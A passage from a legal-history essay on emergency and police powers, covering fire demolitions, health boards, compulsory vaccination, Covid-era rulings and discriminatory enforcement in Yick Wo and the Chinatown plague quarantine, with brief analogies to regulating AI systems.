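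This account is only partly accurate. Clarendon did write that on the first night the mayor dared not pull down houses without the owners' consent. The lawyers were away because the fire came outside the legal term, as Inner Temple Library's *The Great Fire of London* (2019) explains. But the mayor soon had royal authority to pull houses down. Pepys's diary entry for the first day of the fire, *Sunday 2 September 1666*, records that the king sent him to tell the mayor to "spare no houses". Pepys found the mayor exhausted and complaining that he had been pulling down houses, but that the fire overtook him faster than he could do it.

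The fire did not reach the Temple, where many of the lawyers had their chambers, until two days later. The mayor's fear of a lawsuit may have lost London its best chance of stopping the fire, but it cannot explain the loss of the lawyers' furniture. McKean was still right that an official who expects to pay for every house he pulls down will tend to wait until he is certain, and by then it may be too late.

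### Surocco's house and goods

On 24 December 1849 a fire broke out in San Francisco, which still used Mexican law and offices. John Geary was the first alcalde, a combination of mayor and magistrate. On the advice of several members of the town council, he had a building blown up with gunpowder to stop the fire. It belonged to Pascal Surocco and others, who were carrying out their goods and could have saved more of them, perhaps all. The fire reached the site a few minutes later and spread past it.

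The owners sued Geary personally for $65,000, and a trial court awarded them $7,500. The Supreme Court of California reversed the award in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853). Chief Justice Murray wrote that a house about to spread a fire becomes a nuisance that anybody may lawfully destroy. Otherwise, he reasoned, one stubborn owner could ruin a city to protect a building certain to burn.

The owners also relied on the state constitution, which required compensation when private property was taken for public use. Murray answered that Geary had not exercised eminent domain, because he had destroyed the house for the benefit of individuals or the city and "not properly of the State". This distinction is weak, since the city got its powers from the state.

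The goods were harder to deal with than the house, which was worth almost nothing once the fire was minutes away. The goods still had some value because their owners were rescuing them. Murray replied that if officials had to wait for owners to empty their buildings, the fire would often arrive first and the demolition would be useless. That is a good reason to let Geary demolish the house without waiting, but it does not explain why Surocco should bear the loss.

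Geary's own lawyers had mentioned a fairer solution. Under general average, a rule of maritime law, the owners of a ship and its surviving cargo share the cost of whatever the crew threw overboard to save them. The lawyers argued that if anyone had to pay Surocco, it should be the people whose buildings the demolition had helped to save. Murray did not take this up, but he hoped that the legislature would provide for compensation.

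Murray also left unclear how certain an official had to be. He described the question as one of good faith and "apparent necessity", but later wrote that the necessity must be clearly shown in every case. He did not have to choose between these standards, because Geary's judgment had turned out to be right.

It had not done so for a man named Dunbar, whose building Geary blew up during the same fire. In the California Supreme Court's *Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco* (1850), referees had found that the fire would not inevitably have destroyed the building. Dunbar sued the city instead of Geary, and lost. The next year, in *Correas v. City of San Francisco*, the court applied the same rule to a building that the mayor had ordered pulled down. The city therefore benefited from its officials' decisions without paying for their mistakes, and an owner like Dunbar could only try suing the alcalde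 himself.

### Who got paid in New York

A New York act of 1813 had dealt with part of this problem. It allowed the mayor to order a building destroyed to stop a fire if two aldermen agreed. A jury then assessed damages for the owner and anyone else with an interest in the building, and the city paid.

On the night of 16 December 1835, a fire in the business district destroyed nearly 700 buildings. It was so cold that water froze in the hoses. Mayor Cornelius Lawrence decided to blow up buildings in the fire's path, but the gunpowder had to come from across the East River because the law kept large stocks out of the city.

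The outcome of the lawsuits that followed depended on the wording of the act. In *Mayor v. Lord* (1837), merchants who leased one of the buildings won compensation for both their lease and their goods inside. In *Russell v. Mayor* (1845), the state's highest court denied compensation for goods whose owners had no interest in the building, so a merchant who rented space there could be paid for his goods while one who only stored goods there could not. American Print Works, a textile company, sued Lawrence personally in New Jersey, where the courts accepted his defence of necessity after years of litigation.

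A similar Massachusetts statute required towns to pay for houses that their fire officers ordered demolished, unless the houses would have burned anyway. But to recover, owners had to show that the officers had followed the correct procedure. In *Bowditch v. Boston* (1879), which arose from the great Boston fire of 1872, the U.S. Supreme Court denied compensation because the fire engineers had not jointly given the order the statute required.

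### Boards of health

A fire usually burns out within days, but an epidemic can last for months, and the danger may come from a person. Authorities responded to epidemics with quarantine, which means detaining people, ships or goods that may carry a disease until the risk has passed. By the early eighteenth century, a Massachusetts law let local officials isolate people with smallpox in separate houses and requisition houses and nurses for the purpose. Officials sometimes used quarantines to target unpopular minorities rather than to control disease.

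Towns gradually gave this work to boards of health. A board could make general orders, such as a rule about where people could keep pigs, and could also enter a property, clear away the filth and charge the owner. By 1882 Massachusetts had so much law of this kind that the state board commissioned Piper, a lawyer on Cambridge's board, to write a handbook of it, the *Manual for the Use of Boards of Health of Massachusetts* (1882).

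Because a board could act directly, an owner might have to pay for its mistake. In *Salem v. Eastern Railroad* (1868), the Massachusetts court held that when a city sues an owner for the cost of removing a nuisance, he can argue that there was no nuisance if the board decided the matter without hearing him.

New York created the most powerful of these boards in February 1866, when people expected cholera to arrive from Europe. The Metropolitan Board of Health covered New York, Brooklyn and the surrounding area. It had four commissioners chosen by the governor, three of them doctors. The health officer of the port and the four police commissioners also sat on the board, so it could use the police to carry out its orders.

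The Metropolitan Board of Health normally had to serve an order on an owner, who could ask for a hearing. In a "great and imminent peril to the public health" it could go much further, but only while a proclamation by the governor was in force. In *Metropolitan Board of Health v. Heister* (1868), New York's Court of Appeals upheld the board's ordinary powers against a butcher who claimed a right to a jury.

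Cholera killed about 1,100 people in New York City in 1866, compared with more than 5,000 in 1849, when the city was smaller. The board disinfected houses and isolated the sick, and it probably deserves some of the credit. St. Louis, a much smaller city without such a board, lost about 3,500 people that year. But cholera epidemics varied widely for reasons that had little to do with officials, so we cannot tell from these figures how many lives the board saved.

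### The horse at Rehoboth

In Rehoboth, Massachusetts, the local board of health killed a man's horse because state commissioners had condemned it as having glanders, a contagious disease that can also kill people. The owner sued the board's members. The trial judge found that the horse had been healthy but held that the commissioners' order protected the men who carried it out.

In *Miller v. Horton* (1891), Holmes reversed that decision for a majority of the Massachusetts court. The statute required the commissioners to have infected horses killed without paying the owners. He read it literally, as giving them no power over healthy horses, partly because a broader reading might have made it unconstitutional.

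He accepted that nobody could hold a jury trial before killing an animal that might infect others. But an owner who could not have a hearing beforehand had to have one afterwards. The legislature could provide this by paying for healthy animals killed by mistake, as it did for houses pulled down in a fire. If it did not, the owner could sue the officials.

Holmes also considered the argument that self-protection justifies killing every horse that a competent board believes to be infected. An earlier case had let the state require the disinfection of all imported rags, clean or dirty, at the owners' expense. He answered that the legislature had declared all imported rags dangerous, so an owner could dispute only whether his rags were imported, but it had declared only infected horses dangerous, so an owner could dispute whether his horse was infected. Holmes added that self-protection requires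 only what is "actually necessary", a stricter test than the apparent necessity Murray had mentioned in the San Francisco case.

This rule gives the official a bad incentive. Suppose a horse worth $100 has an 80 per cent chance of having glanders and may infect a whole stable. The town would want the official to kill it. But if he does, he has a 20 per cent chance of having to pay $100 of his own money, and he gains nothing if he is right. If he leaves the horse alone, he probably pays nothing, even if the other horses die. Holmes acknowledged that few people might be willing to carry out orders on these terms.

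Justice Devens dissented. He thought the commissioners' decision should protect the men who acted on it, just as a court's warrant protects an officer even if the court made a mistake. Courts in other states adopted rules closer to his. In *Raymond v. Fish* (1883), Connecticut's highest court protected health officers who had honestly and reasonably believed they were removing a nuisance. In *Valentine v. Englewood* (1908), New Jersey's highest court protected officials who had quarantined a family for a disease it did not have.

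A good-faith rule removes the official's fear but also much of his reason to check carefully, since the owner bears the loss from a mistake. Holmes's other option, paying the owner from public funds, seems better than either rule because the official can act quickly and the public, which benefits from the caution, pays for it. The statute already provided compensation for animals with other diseases if their owners were not at fault, which gave farmers a reason to keep their animals healthy and report sick ones. A legislature would face the same choice if it let officials switch off an AI system they believed was dangerous.

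The U.S. Supreme Court accepted part of Holmes's approach in *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), which concerned 47 barrels of poultry that city inspectors considered rotten. The Court held that the city could destroy bad food without a hearing because the owner could sue afterwards and try to prove that the food had been good. Today, however, qualified immunity usually protects officials from federal damages claims unless they violated a clearly established right.

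### Compulsory vaccination

Smallpox killed 270 people in Boston between 1901 and 1903. In February 1902 the board of health in neighbouring Cambridge ordered everyone who had not been successfully vaccinated in the previous five years to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a Lutheran minister, refused. He said that vaccination had made him seriously ill as a child and had also harmed one of his sons. The penalty for refusing was five dollars, and the law did not authorize anyone to vaccinate him by force.

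Jacobson wanted to present evidence that vaccination was dangerous and ineffective, but the trial judge excluded it. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction by seven votes to two. Justice Harlan wrote that the legislature must have known that some doctors opposed vaccination, and was entitled to side with the majority of doctors, who supported it. A jury did not have to decide the medical question again for each person who refused.

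Harlan also said that courts could intervene if a health measure had no real or substantial relation to public health or plainly invaded constitutional rights, or if officials acted arbitrarily or went far beyond what safety reasonably required. He said it would be cruel and inhuman to vaccinate an adult whose health made it dangerous, and that courts could protect such a person. Jacobson did not qualify for this protection because he had not shown that he was unfit for vaccination at the time.

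These limits did not always restrain judges. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Holmes, by then on the U.S. Supreme Court, cited Harlan's opinion in *Jacobson* to uphold the forced sterilisation of a woman whom Virginia considered "feeble-minded". Harlan had approved a small fine during an epidemic, but the surgery was irreversible and there was no emergency.

From 1853, parents in England had to have their babies vaccinated within about three months of birth, whether or not there was smallpox nearby. After an Act of 1867, magistrates could fine parents repeatedly for the same child, and some parents went to prison for not paying. Working-class families suffered most, since a fine of up to a pound could be a week's wages. In 1885 tens of thousands of people demonstrated in Leicester, where many parents had stopped complying.

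Leicester relied instead on finding cases quickly, isolating the patients and quarantining the people they had met. It did much better in the epidemic of the early 1890s than supporters of compulsion had predicted, although its hospital used vaccinated nurses. Leicester's results made it harder to argue that no lesser remedy would work.

In 1898 Parliament exempted parents from compulsory vaccination of their child if they could satisfy two magistrates that they conscientiously believed it would harm the child. Parents had four months from the birth to do this, and by the end of the year magistrates had issued more than 200,000 exemption certificates. Some magistrates refused to believe the parents, so in 1907 Parliament required only a formal declaration.

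The English parents won from Parliament the exemption from compulsory vaccination that Jacobson could not get in court. Harlan had asked whether the state could reasonably require vaccination, and many opponents of the English Acts would have lost on that question too. Parliament could also consider whether compulsion was worth the trouble it caused.

### Emergency health powers since 2020

In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, American judges treated *Jacobson* as a reason to leave almost everything to officials. In April 2020 a federal appeals court relied on it to let Texas include most abortions in a ban on non-urgent medical procedures. In May the Supreme Court voted five to four not to block California's limits on church attendance. Chief Justice Roberts cited *Jacobson* and wrote that judges lacked the expertise to second-guess officials while the facts were changing.

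The Court changed course in November, after Justice Barrett replaced Justice Ginsburg. New York had limited religious services to ten people in the worst-affected zones and 25 in the next worst, while many shops in those zones had no cap. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), the majority applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. It found that the state could have used milder rules, such as limits based on the size of the building. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that *Jacobson* involved a different right and a much lighter burden. The decision revived the old question of whether a lesser remedy would have worked, but only for rights the Court considers fundamental.

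Other challenges succeeded because the official lacked the authority to issue the order. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended a national ban on evictions because Congress had not clearly authorized the Centers for Disease Control to impose one. In January 2022 it blocked a federal rule that would have required about 84 million workers to get vaccinated or take regular tests, but it allowed a vaccination requirement for health workers at facilities that received federal funds. Wisconsin's Supreme Court struck down a stay-at-home order in May 2020 because the state's health secretary had skipped the procedure for making rules. In October 2020 Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 emergency law because it let the governor exercise legislative power for as long as she thought the emergency lasted.

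Owners of closed businesses mostly failed to get compensation. In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the governor's closure order was not a taking, partly because it was temporary.

Legislatures probably did more than judges to restrict emergency powers. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had permanently weakened public health authority by September 2021. Kentucky's legislature limited many of the governor's emergency orders to 30 days unless it agreed to extend them, and Pennsylvania's voters limited disaster declarations to 21 days. In 2025 Idaho barred most businesses, schools and public bodies from requiring medical treatment, including vaccination.

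Vaccination requirements mostly survived in court. In July 2025 the full Ninth Circuit relied on *Jacobson* to uphold a Los Angeles school district's former Covid vaccination rule for employees. The employees had argued that the vaccine did not stop people from infecting others, but the judges held that officials could reasonably have thought it protected public health. But in December 2025 the Supreme Court told a lower court to reconsider a challenge by Amish families to New York's school vaccination law, which has no religious exemption.

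Rodriguez (2024), in *The Shape of the Police Power in the Modern Era*, writes that the states' power over health and safety persists "in a remarkably strong form". He is right about the constitutional power, but health officers need statutory authority to use it, and the legislatures of Kentucky and Idaho have narrowed that authority.

### Did emergencies create ordinary regulation?

In *Common Regulation*, Novak (1994) names necessity as one of the legal traditions behind everyday American regulation. In *Legislation, Regulation, and Administration in the American Revolution*, Novak (2025) makes the related argument that revolutionary governments developed wartime emergency measures that then shaped how the states governed in peacetime.

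He starts with a compilation of emergency laws that the Justice Department commissioned during the First World War. Of its more than 1,100 pages, nearly 800 cover the Revolution and only about 50 the Civil War. During the Revolution, Connecticut required a licence to buy goods such as rum, shoes or cheese in more than household quantities, and officials could give one only to people of good character who supported independence. Maryland billeted soldiers in private houses and stopped people from distilling grain into spirits.

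These laws show how much the states were willing to regulate, but they are weaker evidence that emergency measures became ordinary ones. In 1778 commissioners from seven states agreed to regulate prices, but within months Congress advised the states to give up price regulation. The peacetime rules that lasted, such as Boston's on building materials and London's on gunpowder, were often older than the war.

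Novak is more persuasive about how lawyers argued. He points to W. P. Prentice's treatise *Police Powers Arising under the Law of Overruling Necessity*, which bases the whole police power on necessity. Devens's dissent similarly listed pulling down houses in a fire alongside quarantine and other health rules, and concluded that the state need not pay for the losses any of them caused.

This argument is flawed because a temporary order and a standing rule need different justifications. Geary could destroy Surocco's house because the fire was minutes away and he had no time to do anything else. Once the fire was out, he had no power to blow up the house next door. New York's Fire Department could prosecute Foote without proving that his powder was about to explode. The legislature had time to debate that rule, hear objections and decide whether to pay anyone, so the rule was justified by the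 continuing risk to the neighbours rather than by urgency.

New York's legislature recognised this difference in 1866. It created the Metropolitan Board out of fear of cholera, which supports Novak's history, but the board had only its ordinary powers without a proclamation of peril. The federal government was less careful in March 2020, when it used a public health law to expel migrants at the border because of Covid. When it tried to end the policy two years later, a group of states went to court to keep it, mainly because they were worried about immigration. Gorsuch objected in December 2022 that courts should not prolong an order made for one emergency to deal with another. The expulsions continued until May 2023.

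## How courts limited the power, and whom it was used against

In objecting to the border expulsions, Gorsuch repeated a complaint American judges had made since at least the 1830s, that officials were using health powers for other purposes.

By 1900 courts had several tests for a police regulation. Morrow (1900) collected them in *Jew Ho v. Williamson et al*, his ruling on a plague quarantine in San Francisco. The fullest came from *Lawton v. Steele* (1894), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let New York destroy illegal fishing nets. Under that test, the state had to show that the public generally, and not just a particular class of people, needed the measure, and that the means were reasonably necessary for the purpose and "not unduly oppressive upon individuals". Morrow also quoted Harlan's warning, in Peter Mugler's brewery case, that judges should not let "mere pretenses" mislead them.

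Judges usually applied these tests leniently. A Missouri court that Morrow quoted would not look closely at matters on which reasonable people might differ, so an owner normally had to show a glaring fault in the law. A doctor in San Mateo County, California, did so in 1893. He had already built a private hospital for the insane when the county required every such hospital to be fireproof and to have a wall 12 feet high and 18 inches thick, with a single iron door and a combination lock. The state's supreme court held the ordinance unreasonable and void.

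### A graveyard, a bar and a cigar room

In 1830 the Catholic Bishop of Boston bought land for a cemetery in Charlestown. According to Irish Boston's *Request to Bury Irish Children in Charlestown, Massachusetts Refused by Town Selectman*, townspeople feared that the Irish would bring superstition and disease. In May 1832 Bishop Fenwick asked permission to bury children there, and a selectman refused the same day. The town's by-law forbade anyone to bring a corpse into Charlestown, or to bury one brought from elsewhere, without the selectmen's written permission.

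In *Austin v. Murray* (1834), Judge Wilde refused to let Charlestown invade property "under the guise of a police regulation". The town's by-law was much like the burial ban that New York's judges had upheld in *Coates* a few years earlier, but it covered the whole town, including miles of open country where graves endangered nobody. If other towns copied it, Boston would have to bury all its dead within the city, which doctors thought far worse. The selectmen had also refused the bishop a license without giving a reason, and Wilde concluded that they had never meant to license Catholic burials at all. He would have accepted a ban made in good faith for the crowded part of town.

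Later judges quoted that phrase constantly, often just before upholding the law in front of them, as Colt did in the Watertown slaughterhouse case.

In 1855 New York's legislature passed an "Act for the prevention of intemperance, pauperism and crime", which banned selling liquor as a drink and, with small exceptions, keeping any liquor at all. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *People v. William Landon, 1855*, it became a crime on 4 July for Landon to possess liquor he had lawfully owned the day before. A jury acquitted him. Another jury convicted Wynehamer, who had sold small quantities of liquor that he too had owned before the act took effect.

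In *Wynehamer v. the People* (1856), New York's Court of Appeals reversed Wynehamer's conviction under the state's liquor act. Judge Comstock accepted that the legislature could regulate any trade, but he thought this act destroyed the property itself. More than 99 per cent of liquor's value came from selling it to drinkers, and the act left owners almost no lawful option except to pour it away. The state's constitution forbade depriving anyone of property without due process of law, and Comstock held that a statute passed to destroy the property could not itself be that process.

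The state's lawyers cited the power of New York's mayor to blow up houses during a fire. Comstock replied that anyone could act in such an emergency, and that the fire statute only designated an official to judge when one existed. If the same reasoning applied to liquor, he argued, reformers could destroy it anywhere in the state and plead necessity as a defense.

The court's formal propositions, printed at the end of *Wynehamer v. the People*, are much narrower than Comstock's rhetoric. Five of the eight judges held the act void because it covered existing stock, but all eight thought the legislature could ban liquor that people acquired later. The legislature's mistake was therefore failing to exempt existing stock, as other laws had exempted old wooden houses and gunpowder factories. Such an exemption would have been awkward to enforce, since old whisky looks like new whisky. The encyclopedia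 entry *Wynehamer v. People of New York* calls the decision "out of joint with its times", and more than a dozen states had prohibition laws before the Civil War. After the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Mugler in 1887, Comstock's reasoning had little force outside New York.

The Court of Appeals went further in *In re Jacobs* (1885). An 1884 law banned making cigars on any floor of a tenement house where people lived. Jacobs made cigars in one room of the seven-room floor where he lived with his wife and two children, and nobody could smell the tobacco in the other rooms.

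In *In re Jacobs*, Earl held that judges must be able to see that a health law has some relation to public health, that health is "the end actually aimed at", and that the law is suited to that end. He thought this law failed the test. It applied only in New York and Brooklyn, and it left out houses with three families or fewer, however large the families. It also exempted a ground floor with a cigar shop, where there would be even more tobacco, and did not limit how many people slept in a room.

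Earl was right that these exemptions are hard to explain on health grounds. But they do not prove that the law's health purpose was false, because legislatures often exempt the groups that complain most. Earl also relied on his own general knowledge to conclude that tobacco harmed nobody who worked with it. The Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian group, quotes testimony from 1884 about tenement cigar rooms with slimy floors, rotting tobacco and half-naked children crawling through it. Earl had described the law as an attack on cigar makers' freedom to work at home, but Furner, in *The Jacobs Era in U.S. Labor Standards Law and Regulation, 1885-1898*, writes that the ruling bitterly disappointed many of them.

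In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court used similar reasoning to strike down a sixty-hour limit on bakers' work week.

### The laundries of San Francisco

About nine-tenths of San Francisco's houses were wooden, and laundries kept fires burning to heat water and irons. In 1880 the city's board of supervisors made it a crime to run a laundry without the board's consent unless the building was brick or stone. This was a plausible fire rule, similar to the city's fire limits.

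The opinion in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), which FindLaw reproduces, records how San Francisco's supervisors used their power over laundries. The city had about 320 laundries in 1880. Some 310 were wooden, and Chinese owners ran about 240 of the total. Yick Wo had come from China in 1861 and had run a laundry in the same building for 22 years. In 1884 the fire wardens inspected his stoves and certified that they did not endanger the neighbours, and the health officer approved his drains. Yick Wo asked the supervisors for consent to keep operating in June 1885, and they refused a month later.

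The board refused Yick Wo and the two hundred other Chinese owners who applied. It granted every application from people who were not Chinese except that of a Mrs Mary Meagles, and some eighty non-Chinese owners carried on in wooden buildings. The police arrested more than 150 Chinese launderers for working without the board's consent. Yick Wo kept working, and a police judge fined him $10. He did not pay, so he was jailed at the rate of one day for each dollar.

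California's Supreme Court upheld his conviction because it thought the supervisors were the proper judges of fire risk. A federal judge hearing the case of another launderer, Wo Lee, disagreed but deferred to the state court. Both men appealed.

Justice Matthews, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, began with the text of the San Francisco ordinances. An official who licenses taverns has to decide whether the applicant is fit, but the supervisors did not have to judge the applicant or his building. They could refuse a careful man with a safe laundry without giving a reason. Matthews called this "a naked and arbitrary power". He quoted a Maryland decision about a Baltimore ordinance that let the mayor order any steam engine removed on six months' notice. The Maryland judges had struck down the ordinance because nothing in it stopped a mayor from ruining his enemies and sparing his friends.

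Matthews could have stopped there, but he also considered how the supervisors had used their power. The ordinance did not mention race, so a court that read only the text would have seen a badly drafted fire rule. The launderers could not easily attack the supervisors' motives either, because in *Soon Hing v. Crowley* (1885) the Court had refused to consider whether hostility to the Chinese lay behind the city's ban on washing at night. It said that judges could not look into lawmakers' motives unless these were apparent from the law's text or operation, and the 201 refusals were evidence of how this ordinance operated.

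Greater danger from the Chinese laundries could have explained the numbers, but the wardens' certificate ruled that out for Yick Wo. The only difference the city pointed out was that the eighty other laundries had no rooftop scaffolds for drying clothes. If the scaffolds were the danger, the supervisors could have told the owners to take them down. Matthews found no reason for the refusals except hostility to the applicants' race and nationality. He held that even a law "fair on its face" denies equal protection if officials apply it "with an evil eye and an unequal hand". The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, promises equal protection to any person, so it covered the men even though they were not citizens. The Court ordered their release.

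Matthews wrote that the administration of the ordinance was unlawful whatever the supervisors had intended when they passed it, so a city could not defend itself by proving that it had passed the law out of sincere concern about fires. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, goes further and reads the decision as identifying the ordinance's true purpose. The American Institute in Taiwan describes it as the first case in which the Court inferred discrimination from data about how officials applied a law, but few later plaintiffs have had such lopsided figures.

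### A quarantine line behind Stockton Street

In March 1900 doctors found bubonic plague in San Francisco's Chinatown. Health officials then tried to inoculate Chinese residents against their will and to stop them from leaving the city. Judge Morrow forbade both in *Wong Wai v. Williamson* on 28 May, and the board of health asked for a quarantine of Chinatown the same day.

The quarantine covered twelve blocks and about 10,000 residents. Jew Ho ran a grocery inside it, at 926 Stockton Street, and customers from outside could no longer reach him. He sued on behalf of all the district's Chinese residents.

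The board claimed nine plague deaths, and nobody alleged more than eleven. Several doctors testified before Morrow that they had not found a single living patient with plague, and that none of the dead appeared to have infected anyone. J. I. Stephen, who had been a medical officer in London, said that if plague had been present in such crowded streets for three months, there would have been hundreds of cases. Others said the dead had suffered from pneumonia or typhoid.

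Morrow was persuaded mostly by their evidence about the board's method. The board had closed off a whole neighbourhood instead of the houses where people had died. It included two or three blocks where it did not claim there were any cases, and it let everyone inside the line mix freely. Morrow reasoned that if the plague was there, this was likely to spread it.

Morrow also objected to where the line ran. On paper the quarantine followed the streets and applied to everyone inside, but in practice it ran behind certain houses, and on Jew Ho's own block it left out two places belonging to non-Chinese people. The board explained that the Chinese might infect one another. Morrow found this explanation inadequate and applied *Yick Wo*.

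He said that he personally believed there had been no plague in the city. He was wrong, as *Of Medicine, Race, and American Law* (2018) makes clear, and the outbreak went on to kill more than a hundred people by 1904. Some of the doctors he believed worked for Chinese organisations, which had an obvious interest in the answer. But he had left the question to the board, because it had reputable doctors too and had a duty to act even on suspicion. His injunction ended the general quarantine and let the board isolate any house it had reason to think infected. It also let a doctor chosen by a Chinese association attend autopsies. So his medical mistake did relatively little damage. (His theory of contagion was not much better than the board's, since fleas from infected rats carry the disease and rats do not respect a line around a house either.)

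Discrimination probably made the plague harder to control. A few months earlier, officials in Honolulu had set fire to infected buildings and accidentally burned down most of the city's Chinatown. Residents in San Francisco knew this, and some hid their sick and dead from the inspectors.

### When exclusion was the stated purpose

San Francisco's officials had to pretend they treated everyone alike. Earlier in the century, legislatures often did not have to, because keeping certain people out was an accepted use of the police power. The Supreme Court's list of examples in *Lawton* still included "the restraint of vagrants, beggars, and habitual drunkards" alongside the ban on wooden buildings in cities.

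In *New York v. Miln* (1837) the Court upheld part of an 1824 New York law aimed at poor immigrants. The master of every arriving ship had to report each passenger's name, age, birthplace and occupation within 24 hours, or pay $75 for each passenger he left out. Other sections let the mayor demand security in case a passenger needed poor relief. Justice Barbour held that the reporting rule was a regulation of police, not commerce. He wrote that a state could guard against "the moral pestilence of paupers, vagabonds, and possibly convicts" just as it could guard against disease carried by ships. The comparison is bad because poverty isn't contagious, though a poor passenger may cost the city money. Justice Story dissented because he thought the law interfered with Congress's power over foreign commerce, not because it was unfair to the passengers.

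States used similar laws against free Black people. Kate Masur (2021), in *Until Justice Be Done*, shows how these laws grew out of the poor laws, which let towns send away outsiders who might need support. From 1807, Ohio gave each Black person who settled there twenty days to find at least two property owners to guarantee a $500 bond. Officials often ignored the law, but in 1829 Cincinnati announced that it would enforce it. White mobs then attacked Black neighbourhoods, and more than a thousand people left.

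In 1822 South Carolina began jailing free Black sailors for as long as their ships were in port. In 1853 Illinois made it a crime for a Black person to move to the state. Anyone who could not pay the fine could be forced to work for whoever offered to pay it in exchange for the shortest term of labour. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld this law as a police regulation in 1864, during the Civil War.

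The tests in *Austin* and *Jacobs* would not have helped these people much. Wilde had found that Charlestown hid its purpose, but Illinois stated its purpose openly, and a ban on Black migrants does serve the aim of keeping them out. They needed a rule that made the aim itself unlawful. Masur traces how Black and white activists campaigned for such a rule over several decades, won the repeal of most of Ohio's laws in 1849, and shaped the Civil Rights Act of 1866 and the Fourteenth Amendment. Matthews relied on both the amendment and a statute descended from that Act when he freed Yick Wo.

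### Cooley, Tiedeman and Freund

Three legal treatise writers tried to define the limits of the police power. Thomas Cooley, a Michigan judge, published *Constitutional Limitations* in 1868. He gave legislatures broad discretion, but thought that everyone was entitled to live under general rules and that a measure had to be a police regulation in fact. He wrote, in a passage that Earl quoted, that a state could not strip a company of its essential chartered rights under the pretence of regulating it. Prohibition made him uneasy because "the merchant of yesterday becomes the criminal of to-day", but he accepted that the courts had mostly upheld it.

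Christopher Tiedeman, a Missouri law professor who feared socialism, wanted a much firmer limit on the police power. His 1886 treatise confined it to enforcing *sic utere tuo*, the maxim that people must not use their property to injure others. He argued that the state could punish a man for injuring others but not for merely having a vice, so it could not ban the liquor trade outright. His view would allow limits on gunpowder but rule out most laws about wages.

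Ernst Freund, who taught at the University of Chicago, thought in 1904 that the police power had to be elastic because social conditions change. He divided its possible subjects into three groups. He thought the state's control of safety, order and morals was settled, and Rodriguez notes that Freund spent three long chapters on morals alone. He considered the state's control over the production and distribution of wealth debatable, and moral, intellectual and political movements exempt. Within the permitted subjects, he looked to reasonableness and equality to restrain the state.

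Tiedeman's limit would have done little for Yick Wo, though it seems the most protective of the three. Preventing fires is the plainest application of *sic utere tuo*, so a limit only on what the state may regulate would permit an ordinance about wooden laundries. Freund accepted a broader power but joined it to a principle of equality, which fits the case much better. Cooley's demand for general rules would have helped too.

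### Safeguards or less discretion

One lesson of these cases is that the power is sound but needs equal treatment, published standards and judicial review. The remedies support this, since Charlestown could still ban burials in its crowded streets after losing, and San Francisco could still quarantine an infected house. San Francisco could also protect against fire while treating the Chinese fairly.

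Requiring equal treatment can protect a minority because a harsh rule then also falls on people with more political power. Had the supervisors required every laundry to be built of brick, they would have closed at least 230 Chinese businesses, which is worse than what they did. But they would also have closed at least seventy belonging to other people, many of whom could vote, so they would probably have found a cheaper way to prevent fires.

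Published standards alone are weaker protection, because a legislature can write a rule that almost nobody can satisfy, or one that excludes people it disfavors. San Mateo County published a very detailed standard for asylum walls, and Illinois published its ban on Black migrants.

A more pessimistic view is that officials with this much discretion will abuse it whatever the safeguards. The aftermath of the California cases gives this view some support. In 1890, four years after *Yick Wo*, San Francisco ordered its Chinese residents to move within sixty days to a district it had set aside for slaughterhouses and other noxious trades. A federal court struck this down as well. On 16 June 1900, the day after the *Jew Ho* ruling, Chinese residents tried to leave by sea for other parts of California. *Wong Wai v. Williamson* records that they could not get passage without a certificate from the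 federal quarantine officer, who refused to give them one. Judges could strike down each measure, but they could not prevent officials from devising new ones, and meanwhile the launderers were in jail and the grocer had lost his customers.

The pessimists are right about permits that depend on an official's opinion of each applicant, and such permits would carry much the same risk of favouritism among AI companies. They are less convincing about fixed limits. A magistrate who weighs a shopkeeper's powder against a limit of 28 pounds has little room for prejudice. He can still choose whose cellar to search, though, and Cincinnati did great harm merely by deciding to enforce a neglected law. Where officials must use judgment, requiring them to give reasons and keep a record helps. Yick Wo could prove discrimination because the supervisors had decided on every application and the city admitted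 the results. If the fire wardens had instead inspected Chinese laundries more often and more harshly, he would have had far less evidence.

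## Whether the tradition was a liberal one

Yick Wo won because San Francisco's supervisors had treated him unequally. Nobody in the case denied that the city could regulate laundries to prevent fires. Historians disagree about why Americans took this power for granted. Some think early Americans saw all property as subject to the public good from the start. Others think the laws mostly protected people's rights against their neighbours. On the second view, the tradition was liberal in the old sense that the state may restrict a person only to protect others.

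### Novak's well-regulated society

Novak (1996) made the fullest case for the first view in *The People's Welfare*. He read more than a thousand court cases and covered fire safety, markets, roads and rivers, public morals and health. Besides the limits on gunpowder, he found that officials checked the weight and quality of food, licensed trades and closed disorderly houses. He called the result a "well-regulated society".

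Novak's boldest claim, which he had made in 1994, was that lawyers of the early nineteenth century thought of private rights and public values as interwoven, and so did not weigh a merchant's property right against his neighbours' safety as a modern lawyer tends to do. On this view, the merchant's right had never included keeping fifty barrels of gunpowder next to a house, so a limit took nothing from him that a judge needed to weigh.

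In the book he went further and wrote that "Private rights were relative; public rights were absolute." If public duties help to define a private right, the owner may still have a fair claim on the public in return, as when Massachusetts repaid the owners of its oldest mill dams, but an absolute public right leaves the owner no basis for such a claim.

Novak dates the end of this order to about 1877. After that, he argues, a more centralised state and stronger individual rights developed together. He treats *Wynehamer*, the New York liquor case of 1856, as an early sign of the change.

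More recently Novak has looked for the order's beginnings. His 2025 article on the Revolution and its emergency laws describes the provincial congresses, the improvised legislatures that replaced royal government in ten of the thirteen colonies. The first in Massachusetts met at Salem in October 1774, with members from more than 200 towns. It soon told tax collectors not to hand what they collected to the Crown, and arranged to store cannon and powder. It also organised a boycott of East India tea and urged every town to set up a committee to publish the names of people who sold or drank it.

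The regular state legislatures that followed were just as active. In December 1777 New Jersey fixed maximum prices for pig iron, women's shoes, second-crop hay and about two dozen other goods. It also barred farm workers and craftsmen from earning more than double their 1775 wages.

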